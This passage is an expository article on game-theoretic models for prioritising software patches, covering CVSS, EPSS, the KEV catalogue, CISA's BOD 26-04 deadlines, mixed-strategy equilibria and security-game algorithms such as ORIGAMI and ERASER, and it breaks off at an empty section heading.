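# Attacker-Defender Games for Patch Prioritisation

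## Why security teams must choose what to patch, and the game theory used to model the choice

Patch prioritisation means choosing which flaws in an organisation's software to repair first when there are more than its staff have time to fix. Since the 2000s, researchers have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. In their models, a defender picks flaws to repair, an attacker picks flaws to attack, and the damage depends on both choices.

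A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not permit. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only the machines where someone has installed it.

### From discovery to an installed patch

Disclosure of a vulnerability begins when someone, such as one of the vendor's engineers or an outside researcher, finds and reports it. An attacker who finds one will usually tell nobody. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes what happens after a report. An authorised body, often the vendor itself, gives the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a shared reference number. The body can reserve the identifier before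 publishing a record with a description and at least one public reference. Meanwhile, researchers and vendors often exchange a proof of concept, code that demonstrates how an attack would work, and the vendor uses it to write the patch. An attack becomes more likely if the proof of concept becomes public, though CISA cautions that publication alone does not mean that anybody has exploited the flaw or will.

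These events come in no fixed order. Some attackers have an exploit before the vendor knows of the flaw. Others start writing one when the patch comes out, because comparing the old and new code shows what the vendor changed. Until a patch exists, a defender can only use a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature.

Installation is often the slow part. A patch can break other software that relies on the code it changes, so careful teams try it on test machines first. Many servers have to restart, and the owners of a payroll system or a hospital database will want that downtime at night or at the end of the month. In large organisations, a change board may also have to approve the work. Neil Carpenter, an architect at the software company Minimus, expects such boards to make short deadlines hard to meet (Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*). All of this takes up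 the same people's time. Game models usually reduce it to a patching budget, which is the number of patches a defender can install, or the hours they can work, in one period.

Security teams' backlogs of vulnerabilities are growing faster than their budgets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, told SecurityWeek that submissions of new CVEs rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in early 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add severity scores and product lists to every entry.

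According to CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations in the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully repaired, in which case the typical listed flaw stayed open somewhere in the organisation for longer than 43 days. Qualys, a security company, contributed more than a billion repair records to the study (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Verizon (2026) also found that 31% of breaches now start with an exploited vulnerability, more than start with stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years.

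Yet attackers exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities. Carpenter says about 1% of CVEs have publicly known exploitation, but he gives no source, and any such figure leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Even if the true share is several times higher, a team that patches in arbitrary order spends most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks.

### CVSS, EPSS and the KEV catalogue

Security teams mostly rank vulnerabilities by three public signals.

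The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. A scorer records a fixed set of attributes, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much data or control a successful attack would yield, then uses a published method to calculate the score. Most databases show the base score, which does not reflect whether anyone has attacked the flaw.

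The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model fitted to records of past exploitation.

CISA has maintained the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue since 2021. It adds a vulnerability that has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, usually a vendor's update. Failed attempts count as evidence, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up by researchers to attract intruders. Scanning and proofs of concept do not count. A listing is therefore strong evidence that someone has exploited the vulnerability or tried to, but it comes only after at least one attacker has acted.

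A later section reports tests of how well rules based on CVSS and EPSS identify the flaws that attackers go on to exploit.

### What BOD 26-04 requires

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order to civilian federal agencies that supersedes directives from 2019 and 2021. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency of each repair by four factors: whether the vulnerable machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the machine. Agencies had to align their policies with the directive by 7 August, and the new deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services.

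The directive sets a deadline for each of the sixteen combinations of answers, which Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, reproduces in full. They reduce to four tiers:

| Which of the four factors hold | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| KEV listing alone, or any two except automation with total control | 14 days |
| Exposure alone, automation alone, or automation with total control | 60 days |
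| Total control alone, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

If a flaw with a three-day deadline is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether an intruder has already got in. The rules do not use CVSS scores, so a flaw with a high score can wait for the next upgrade if it is on an internal machine, is not in the catalogue and is hard to exploit automatically.

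The tiers are meant to save time on less urgent vulnerabilities as well as require fast work on the most urgent. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade. The article also quotes a LinkedIn post by Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA. He predicted that three-day deadlines would be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today. CISA has already set similarly short deadlines in urgent cases. In late October, it gave agencies a few days to address flaws that attackers were already exploiting in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

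*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, notes that the guidance does not address flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed in its catalogue. For example, if a flaw on an exposed machine gives total control and must be exploited by hand, an agency has three days to repair it once it is listed, but fourteen days before then, even if attackers are already using it.

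### What a ranking leaves out

Each of these signals gives a vulnerability a number or a label, and a team then works down the resulting list. This works well for hazards that don't change in response to the defence, such as worn parts in a fleet of lorries, but an attacker can adapt. If a team patches the top vulnerability and the attacker switches to another that does almost as much harm, the patch has reduced the harm only by the difference between the two.

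The same doubt applies to the 1% figure, because it reflects what attackers chose given how defenders were patching at the time. Some of the other 99% may be impossible to exploit profitably, so patching them would be a waste, but attackers may have ignored others only because easier targets stayed open. Records of past attacks are not enough on their own to separate the two groups.

*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assumption enters the usual way of comparing patching rules. An analyst applies each rule to a record of past exploitation and checks which would have left fewer machines open to the attacks that occurred. Even if the analyst uses only information available on each date, every rule faces the same attacks. But when many organisations adopt a rule, it changes how long each vulnerability stays open, and so which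 exploits are worth an attacker's money. In the paper's simulations, this reaction can reverse which of two rules performs better. Because the costs in those simulations are invented, they show that a reversal is possible but not how often one happens.

The choice of method depends largely on whether attackers react to patching and how fast. An attacker who has already paid for an exploit may keep using it whatever defenders do, and a gang that attacks thousands of companies at once will not notice one company's patching plan. In such cases, ranking vulnerabilities may work quite well. If the attacker does adapt, the defender needs a model with two decision-makers.

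### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game has players, who each choose among actions, and payoffs, the numbers that the players assign to the possible outcomes. On a tram line, for example, a passenger either buys a €3 ticket or rides without one. The operator either sends an inspector, at a cost of €6 per passenger checked, or does not. A passenger caught without a ticket pays a €60 fine, split equally between the operator and the city. Each cell below gives the passenger's payoff first and the operator's second, in euros.

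| | Operator checks | Operator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger buys a ticket | −3, −3 | −3, 3 |
| Passenger rides free | −60, 24 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If the operator never checks, the passenger's best response is to ride free, and the operator's best response to that is to check. Once the operator always checks, the passenger does better to buy a ticket. The operator's best response to a passenger who always buys is not to check, which makes riding free the passenger's best response again.

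A pure strategy means doing the same thing every time, such as always checking or never checking. A mixed strategy picks among actions with stated probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. The tram game has no equilibrium in pure strategies because the best responses go in a circle. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. Finding the one in the tram game takes two short calculations.

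If the operator checks with probability *p*, riding free costs the passenger 60*p* on average, against 3 for a ticket. The two are equal when *p* = 3/60 = 0.05. If the passenger rides free with probability *q*, checking costs the operator 6 and brings in 30 from each free rider, so the operator breaks even when 30*q* = 6, or *q* = 0.2. In equilibrium, the operator checks one ride in twenty and the passenger rides free one time in five.

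The operator's 5% inspection rate depends on the fare and the fine the passenger faces, not on the cost of an inspector. Each player randomises at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from switching strategies. The same is true in patching games, so a defender who wants to randomise well needs to know what the attacker stands to gain.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. The tram game would be zero-sum if inspections were free and the operator kept the whole fine. As it stands, it is a general-sum game, in which the two sides' payoffs need not sum to zero. Many attacks on computers are also general-sum. For example, stolen medical records may earn a thief a few thousand dollars and cost the hospital millions.

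So far neither side has seen the other's plan before choosing. In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it and responds. Say the operator announces that it will check 6% of rides and does so. Riding free now costs €3.60 on average, so the passenger buys a ticket every time, and the operator earns 3 − 0.06 × 6 = €2.64 per ride, compared with €2.40 in the Nash equilibrium. The gain depends on the operator keeping its commitment. With every passenger paying, it would save money by calling off the inspectors, and if passengers expected that, they would stop buying tickets.

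In Gianini and colleagues' model, which Jiang and colleagues summarise, the defender and attacker choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Jiang and colleagues instead use a leader-follower game, in which defenders commit to a rule and the attacker observes it before paying to develop exploits. BOD 26-04 fits the leader's role fairly well because CISA publishes the deadlines and, for each CVE, the answers to three of the four questions. An attacker can often answer the fourth, whether a machine faces the internet, with a scan. But an attacker cannot tell from the directive which day a particular agency will install a particular patch.

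## A game with two vulnerabilities and one patch

The smallest game in which an attacker can adapt to a patch has two flaws and enough staff time to repair one. *A game theoretic approach to vulnerability patching* (Gianini, Cremonini and colleagues, 2015) solves a game of this size as a variant of a search game. In a search game, one player with limited time or fuel looks for another who wants to stay hidden, as when a destroyer hunts a submarine. Patching is similar if the attacker is looking for the flaw that the defender has left open. The paper stresses that attackers have limited resources too. Every attack takes effort, so an attacker has to choose among flaws.

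### Losses of 10 and 6

Suppose a company has flaw A in the software behind its online shop and flaw B in its customer database. The company loses 10 (in thousands of euros, say) if someone attacks A while it is open, and 6 if someone attacks B while it is open. Attacking a patched flaw causes no loss. The attacker is a saboteur whose gain equals the company's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. The company patches one flaw and the saboteur attacks one, neither knowing the other's choice. Each cell shows the company's loss.

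| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0 | 6 |
| Patch B | 10 | 0 |

A ranking by severity puts A first, but if the company always patches A, the saboteur attacks B and the company loses 6. Always patching B would lose it 10, so always patching A is its best pure strategy against someone who knows its habits. Always patching A isn't part of an equilibrium, because a company that expects an attack on B would rather patch B, and then the saboteur would rather attack A. The best responses form a cycle, as they did in the tram game.

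Now let the company patch A with probability *p* and B otherwise. An attack on A succeeds when the company has patched B, so it yields 10(1 − *p*) on average. An attack on B succeeds when the company has patched A, and yields 6*p*. The saboteur picks whichever is larger. A low *p* makes A the better target and a high *p* makes B the better one, so the company's loss is smallest where the two are equal:

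10(1 − *p*) = 6*p*, which gives *p* = 10/16 = 0.625.

Either attack then yields 3.75 on average, compared with the 6 the company loses if it always patches A. Patching A more or less often raises the loss. If the company patches A half the time, the saboteur attacks A and gains 5 on average. If it patches A three-quarters of the time, the saboteur attacks B and gains 4.5.

The saving comes entirely from the saboteur not knowing which flaw is open. A saboteur who could find out would always attack that flaw, and the company would do best to patch A every time.

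For any two losses, the company should patch the worse flaw with a probability equal to that flaw's share of the total, here 10/16. Its expected loss is that probability times the smaller loss, or 0.625 × 6 = 3.75. Randomising therefore helps most when the flaws are about equally bad, when it roughly halves the loss. If the loss from A were 60 instead of 10, the company would patch A 91% of the time and lose 5.45 on average, only slightly less than the 6 it would lose by always patching the worse flaw.

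### Why the attacker aims at the lesser flaw

In equilibrium, the saboteur's mixture makes the company indifferent between its two patches. If the saboteur attacks A with probability *q*, the company's expected loss is 6(1 − *q*) when it patches A, since only attacks on B then do damage, and 10*q* when it patches B. These are equal when *q* = 6/16 = 0.375. The saboteur therefore attacks A, the more damaging flaw, three times in eight and B five times in eight.

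The company patches A more often, so an attack on A succeeds 37.5% of the time and an attack on B 62.5% of the time. An attack on B does less damage, but its higher chance of success exactly makes up for this, so the saboteur has no reason to prefer either flaw on any single attack.

The saboteur keeps to these frequencies because the company would react to any change. If the saboteur attacked A half the time, the company could patch A every time and lose 3. If the saboteur attacked A a quarter of the time, the company could patch B every time and lose 2.5. Both losses are below 3.75. For the same reason, the saboteur attacks A less often when A becomes more dangerous. If A's loss rises to 20, the company patches it 77% of the time and the saboteur attacks it 23% of the time.

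The equilibrium also produces misleading incident records. The saboteur gets in through A in 14% of rounds and through B in 39%, and fails in the other 47%, so nearly three in four successful attacks come through B, the lesser flaw. A team that planned from its own incident reports might decide to patch B every time, and would then lose 10 a round through A. This is a small example of the problem that Jiang and colleagues found when they replayed old attacks against new patching rules.

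### What the mixture guarantees

Gianini and colleagues present the equilibrium as a prediction of what rational players will do. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy also limits its expected loss even if the attacker is not rational. A company that patches A with probability 0.625 loses 3.75 on average whether the saboteur always attacks A, always attacks B or mixes the two in any proportion.

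*Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) uses an equilibrium in this way. In its worked example, a system administrator has two defensive actions and chooses patching with probability 0.875. In equilibrium, the attacker tries a buffer overflow (feeding a program more data than it has room for) about a quarter of the time and otherwise attempts remote access. According to the paper, the administrator's guarantee holds even if the forecast of the attacker's behaviour is wrong, as long as the list of possible attacks is right. In the company's case, an unlisted third flaw would invalidate that guarantee.

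The mixture limits the company's average loss whichever vulnerability is attacked, but it also keeps the company from benefiting from an attacker's mistakes. Against a saboteur who always attacks A, the company still loses 3.75 on average, while it would lose nothing by always patching A.

The guarantee also covers only the average. In any one round, the company loses 0, 6 or 10, and in equilibrium it loses 10 about one time in seven. Always patching A prevents a loss of 10. A company that could survive a loss of 6 but not of 10 should therefore enter a figure for A much larger than the money at stake. Its equilibrium strategy will then be to patch A nearly every time. The 2022 paper deals with this more directly by treating the damage from each pair of actions as random, so that its guarantee covers the chance of high damage as well as the average.

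### When a pure strategy is enough

Randomising helps the company only if patching A gives the saboteur a reason to switch to B. A poor patch may not do this, for instance because it doesn't reach every machine or because attackers find a way around it. Suppose the company still loses *r* when A is attacked after being patched. The saboteur's average gain from attacking A is then *rp* + 10(1 − *p*), and setting this equal to 6*p* gives *p* = 10/(16 − *r*).

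| Loss through A after patching (*r*) | Probability of patching A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

The less effective the patch, the more often the company installs it. A less effective patch makes A a better target, so the company has to patch A more often to keep the saboteur from attacking it every time. Once *r* reaches 6, a patched A is at least as good a target as an open B, and the saboteur attacks A whatever the company does. The company's best response is to patch A every time, since a loss of 6 or 8 is still less than 10, so the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. If losses are proportional to the number of machines left vulnerable, this happens when the patch for A reaches 40% of machines or fewer.

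If each patch reduces harm, the zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium only if the worse flaw does at least as much harm after patching as the lesser flaw, B, does while open. An imperfect patch for B changes the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium but never removes the need to mix.

The attacker's costs can also determine which flaw to patch. So far the saboteur has attacked for free, and one side's gain has been the other's loss. In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues charge the attacker for developing an exploit, which is their only departure from a zero-sum game. Suppose that an exploit for B costs 7 to build and can earn only 6. Nobody will attack B even if it is never patched, so the company can patch A every time and lose nothing. In this case the severity ranking gives the right answer.

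When each exploit costs 4, both flaws are worth attacking if they are open. A company that always patches A will lose 6 through B, leaving the saboteur a profit of 2. But if the company patches A with probability 0.625, either attack brings in 3.75 on average, which is less than it costs, so the saboteur does better not to attack. Any probability between 0.6 and 0.667 has this effect. The company can therefore deter the saboteur by choosing its patch unpredictably, even though always choosing the same patch would not.

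That protection ends abruptly when the cost falls below 3.75. At a cost of 3, the saboteur attacks in every round and the company's expected loss jumps from zero to 3.75. Jiang and colleagues raise the possibility that automation will make exploits cheaper to develop, which would push the cost of exploiting some real flaws below such a threshold.

There is evidence that attackers weigh effort in roughly this way. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that an attacker puts off deploying a new attack until it promises more than the existing ones, and they test this on two million attack signatures. They find that attackers who aim at the whole internet update their tools slowly, adding exploits for a few easy flaws at a time. The deterrence result fits a targeted attacker better, because an attacker who aims at the whole internet spreads the work of building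 an exploit over thousands of victims, so a single company's randomising would deter almost nobody.

### When the attacker wants something else

A thief's interests differ from a saboteur's. Shutting down the online shop through A costs the company 10 but might earn a thief only 4 in ransom. Stealing the customer database through B might earn the thief 12 from its sale but cost the company only 6, because much of the harm falls on the customers. Assume again that attacks are free. Each cell now shows the company's payoff first and the thief's second.

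| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0, 0 | −6, 12 |
| Patch B | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the company keeps patching A with probability 0.625, the thief earns 1.5 on average from A and 7.5 from B, and attacks B every time. The company would then want to patch B every time, so the old mixture is no longer part of an equilibrium. The new one has to leave the thief indifferent:

4(1 − *p*) = 12*p*, which gives *p* = 4/16 = 0.25.

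The company now patches the flaw that would hurt it more only one time in four, although its own losses have not changed. As in the tram game, each player's mixture depends on the other side's payoffs. Since the company's payoffs are the same as before, the thief's mixture is the same as the saboteur's, with *q* = 0.375, and the company's expected loss stays at 3.75.

A general-sum model can include much more than two sets of values. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025), for example, gives the attacker and defender separate reward functions that depend on the probability and cost of each exploit, the value of each machine in a network and the defender's cost of setting up honeypots.

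The table below compares the company's average loss under the two plans, to help decide whether it should move from 0.625 to 0.25.

| What the thief does | Company patches A with probability 0.625 | Company patches A with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks A every time | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Attacks B every time | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Attacks A with probability 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

If the thief plays the equilibrium, the company's expected loss is the same under both plans. If the company has misjudged the thief, its expected loss may be twice as high under the new plan. For instance, if A is worth 5 to the thief rather than 4, a thief who knows that the company patches A one time in four will attack A every time.

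The old plan needs no information about the thief. Similarly, the tram operator can secure its equilibrium €2.40 per ride by checking one ride in ten, without knowing the passenger's payoffs. This does not hold in every general-sum game, but in this one the company needs the thief's values only to play its half of the equilibrium, not to protect itself. Those values become more useful if the company can commit to a plan that the thief sees before choosing, which a later section covers.

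### The two-round game and what remained open

Gianini and colleagues extended the simultaneous version of the game and worked through a two-round example in which the players take turns and see only part of what the other has done. The second round matters because the saboteur can learn from the first. Suppose that the company installs one patch and then has to withstand two attacks, and that a second attack through an open flaw does as much damage as the first. The saboteur cannot see the patch but can see whether the first attack worked. With one patch and two flaws, that is enough to work out which flaw is open, so the second attack always succeeds.

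The company still patches A with probability 0.625, because the saboteur's gain in the second round is the same whichever flaw the first attack tried. But its expected loss over the two rounds is 11.25, against 12 if it always patches A. Randomising therefore reduces the expected loss by only about 6% over two rounds, compared with 37.5% in one. The saboteur now aims the first attack at B seven times in eight, since the company has an extra reason to patch A, which is that it would lose 10 in the second round as well if it left A open. If the company could install the other patch between the two attacks, it would lose nothing in the second round, and its expected loss would go back to 3.75. The benefit of randomising therefore depends on how soon the company can install the second patch.

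Gianini and colleagues solved only a few prototype cases and left more realistic models for later work. Their players choose individual patches and attacks, while a security team usually sets a rule for a whole backlog, as the defenders do in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. Gianini and colleagues also assume that both sides are rational, want the best return on their effort and understand the other side's problem as well as their own. They hoped the resulting probabilities could help to partly automate patch selection, but that would require a loss figure for every flaw and a way to solve the game for thousands of flaws.

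## Many vulnerabilities and a limited budget

A team with hundreds of flaws in its backlog faces the same problem as the company with two, and much the same arithmetic solves it if every patch takes the same amount of work. Most of the theory comes from research on security games, in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target and an attacker strikes one target. In patching, the flaws are the targets and the patches are the guards. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016), Los Angeles International Airport has used such games to place checkpoints, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used them to assign marshals to flights.

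### The equal-risk formula

Suppose a company has *n* flaws. An attack on flaw *i* does *v*ᵢ of damage if the flaw is open and none if the company has patched it. The company can install *m* patches per period, and a saboteur attacks one flaw without seeing which ones are open. Let *c*ᵢ be the coverage of flaw *i*, the probability that the company patches it. Attacking flaw *i* does *v*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ) of damage on average, and the saboteur chooses the flaw with the largest average damage.

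The company wants to keep that largest figure as low as it can. To hold it at some level λ, the company can ignore every flaw with a loss of λ or less, but each of the others needs coverage of at least 1 − λ/*v*ᵢ. Lower values of λ need more coverage, and the coverage figures add up to the average number of patches per period, which cannot exceed *m*. The best λ is therefore the one that uses up the budget:

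*c*ᵢ = 1 − λ/*v*ᵢ where *v*ᵢ is greater than λ, and 0 elsewhere, with λ set so that the *c*ᵢ sum to *m*.

Every flaw that the company ever patches then carries the same average damage, λ. If the worst *k* flaws receive coverage, adding up their figures gives

λ = (*k* − *m*) / (1/*v*₁ + … + 1/*v*ₖ).

Suppose the company from the previous section has a third flaw, C, in its staff booking system. The losses are 10 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C. With one patch, covering all three flaws would give λ = 2/0.6 = 3.33. This exceeds the loss from C, so C drops out. Covering only A and B gives λ = 1/0.267 = 3.75, with coverage of 0.625 and 0.375, as before. C is always open, but the saboteur doesn't attack it because it would yield only 3, compared with an expected 3.75 from A or B.

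With two patches, all three flaws qualify. λ is 1/0.6 = 1.67, and coverage is 0.83 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.44 for C. The saboteur keeps the company indifferent by attacking C, the least harmful flaw, most often, in five attacks out of nine.

Coverage figures give the frequency of each patch but not which patches to install together. To choose the pairs, the company can lay the three figures end to end on a line of length 2, so that A runs from 0 to 0.83, B from there to 1.56 and C from there to 2. In each period it draws a random number between 0 and 1, then patches the flaw at that point on the line and the flaw one unit further along. Over 18 periods, it will on average patch A and B ten times, A and C five times, and B and C three times. No flaw takes up more than one unit, so the two points never land on the same flaw. The method works for any number of equal patches. Kiekintveld, Jain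 and colleagues (2009) prove in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* that if the guards are interchangeable and each can protect any one target, every set of coverage figures within the budget has a schedule that matches it.

### What another patch is worth

λ is the loss that remains after the company has spent its budget as well as it can, so the fall in λ measures the value of extra capacity.

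| Patches per period | Loss if the company always patches the worst flaws | Loss under the equal-risk plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first patch saves 6.25, the second 2.08 and the third 1.67. If losses are in thousands of euros and the saboteur attacks once a month, a second monthly patch is worth having as long as it costs less than about €2,080 in staff time. If attacks come only once in ten months, that limit falls to about €208.

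Randomising is worthwhile when only a few flaws compete for the last patches. Suppose instead that a company can install five patches and has five flaws that would each cause a loss of 100 if exploited, and 995 that would each cause a loss of 10. If it always patches the five worst, the saboteur gains 10. The equal-risk plan lowers this to 9.995 but leaves each of the five worst flaws open about one period in ten. Few teams would accept that exchange, and a severity ranking is nearly optimal here. To bring the loss below 10, the company must give every one of the 995 lesser flaws some chance of being patched, and five patches spread over that many flaws give each very little protection.

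### Patches that take different amounts of time

Suppose that patching A takes four hours, while B and C take one hour each, and the team has four hours per period. It seems natural to count hours instead of patches, so the coverage of A, B and C must satisfy 4*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ = 4. The formula then gives λ = 2/0.9 = 2.22, with coverage of 0.78, 0.63 and 0.26.

No schedule produces those figures. In four hours the team can patch A alone, or B and C together, but not both A and B, so the coverage of A and B cannot add up to more than 1, whereas in the formula's answer it adds up to 1.41. The best feasible plan patches A with probability 0.625 and otherwise patches B and C. It loses 3.75, and the team has two idle hours whenever it patches B and C.

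| Hours per period | Loss from the formula | Loss under the best real plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.53 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Extra capacity now reduces the loss in jumps. The first three hours do not reduce the loss from this saboteur, because A stays open. The fifth hour cuts the loss by more than half, because the team can then patch any two of the three flaws.

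The formula is correct for a team whose limit is an average. If the team may work six hours in one period and none in another, as long as it averages four, it can decide on each patch independently, using the formula's frequencies, and reach 2.22. Allowing hours to move between weeks therefore improves the result even if the total stays the same.

Bai, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Mixed Strategies for Security Games with General Defending Requirements*, study the general problem, in which targets need different amounts of defence, such as cities that need different quantities of vaccine. They prove that the formula's loss is never higher than the true optimum, and that the best real plan loses no more than the formula would give if the budget were reduced by the largest single requirement. The second bound is no help in the three-flaw example, since patching A uses the whole budget. But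 a department with 400 hours and no patch longer than four can do at least as well as the formula's figure for 396 hours. The gap between the formula and the best real plan is then at most 1% of the difference between the worst flaw's loss and λ.

Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. To see why, suppose all flaws are equally harmful and the backlog takes exactly two weeks to patch. A weekly plan can halve the loss only if the patches split into two batches of exactly one week each, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard. This is only a mild obstacle for patching, because estimates of patching time are never that precise.

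### Specialised staff and bundled updates

Coverage figures may match no schedule because of engineers' skills as well as their hours. One engineer may know the databases and another the web servers. Suppose one engineer can patch only the online shop (A), a colleague can patch only B and C, and each has time for one patch. The first engineer always patches A, and the colleague patches B two times in three and C otherwise, which leaves a loss of 2 instead of 1.67.

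The coverage figures remain achievable as long as each engineer patches one flaw at a time. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, writes the plan as a table with a row for each guard, a column for each target, and the probability of that assignment in each cell. No row or column adds up to more than 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, the table is therefore an average of definite assignments, each of which sends every guard to at most one target. A fast procedure finds these assignments.

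This fails when updates are bundled. Vendors often repair several flaws in one update, and a team cannot always install only part of it. In an example adapted from Korzhyk, six flaws fall into two groups of three. Each group has three updates, each repairing a different pair of flaws, and the team can install three updates in total. If it installs each of the six updates half the time, every flaw is in two updates, so adding the probabilities gives it a coverage of 1 and the loss seems to be zero. But repairing a whole group takes two updates, so repairing both takes four, and any three updates leave at least one flaw open.

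Korzhyk shows that this kind of problem can still be solved in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if each bundle covers at most two targets and the guards are interchangeable. The problem becomes NP-hard with bundles of three, or with bundles of two if the guards have different abilities.

Besides patches, teams have defences such as filters and workarounds, which stop some kinds of attack better than others. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) models this with a matrix that has a weight for each pair of defence and attack type.

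### Algorithms for large backlogs

The direct way to solve any of these games is to list every set of patches the team could install and find the best mixture of those sets. Choosing ten of 100 flaws to patch gives 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets, the same count Kiekintveld and colleagues give for assigning ten guards to 100 targets. Their methods instead use the coverage figures, one for each flaw.

For a zero-sum game with equal patches, a linear program is enough. This is a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves very large ones. Here it reads:

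minimise λ, subject to *v*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ) ≤ λ for every flaw, *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *m*, and every *c*ᵢ between 0 and 1.

A backlog of 100 flaws needs 101 variables.

ORIGAMI, one of the algorithms in the 2009 paper, reaches the answer without a general solver. With losses of 10, 6 and 3 and two patches, it runs like this:

1. Sort the flaws by what the attacker gains from each when it is open, and start with no coverage. The attacker's best target is A, worth 10.
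2. Cover A until it is worth no more than B. This takes 0.4 of a patch and brings A down to 6.
3. Cover A and B together until both are worth no more than C. Their coverage rises to 0.7 and 0.5, which uses 1.2 patches in all.
4. No flaws are left to add, so spread the remaining 0.8 of a patch over all three in proportion to 1/*v*ᵢ, which keeps them equally attractive. Coverage ends at 0.83, 0.72 and 0.44.

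A budget of one patch would be too small for step 3, so the algorithm would stop with A and B and divide the remaining 0.6 between them. It also stops if a flaw reaches full coverage and the attacker still targets it, as happened in the previous section when the patch for A was poor enough.

ORIGAMI solves the leader-follower version of both zero-sum and general-sum games. It requires that covering an attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. As in the smaller games, the coverage depends only on the attacker's payoffs. With one patch and a thief who values A at 4 and B at 12, ORIGAMI covers A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75, the same mixture that made the thief indifferent earlier.

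ERASER, from the same paper, drops the requirement about who benefits from coverage. It is a mixed-integer program, meaning a linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each flaw has a coverage figure and a marker *a*ᵢ, and exactly one marker equals 1, for the flaw that the attacker chooses. The program maximises the defender's payoff *d* under two conditions that use a very large number *Z*:

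- *d* minus the defender's payoff from an attack on flaw *i* is at most (1 − *a*ᵢ)*Z*.
- *k* minus the attacker's payoff from flaw *i* lies between 0 and (1 − *a*ᵢ)*Z*.

For the chosen flaw, the right-hand side is zero, so *d* cannot exceed the defender's payoff there and *k* equals the attacker's payoff. For every other flaw, *Z* makes the upper limit too loose to matter, and the condition requires only that the attacker could not have gained more than *k* by attacking that flaw instead. The attacker's choice is therefore always a best response. Korzhyk gets the same result by solving one ordinary linear program for each target. Each program finds the defender's best coverage on the assumption that the attacker prefers that target, and the defender uses the best of these solutions.

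On random games with 20 targets and five guards, the fastest earlier method took 4.68 minutes on average, and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) describes a variant whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of targets, provided that an attacker gains nothing from a covered target. Such methods can handle a backlog of thousands of flaws, but constraints on what the defender can do in one period are much harder to handle. According to *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), the best exact method for scheduling air marshals at the time could handle about 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day.

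### Adding one patch set at a time

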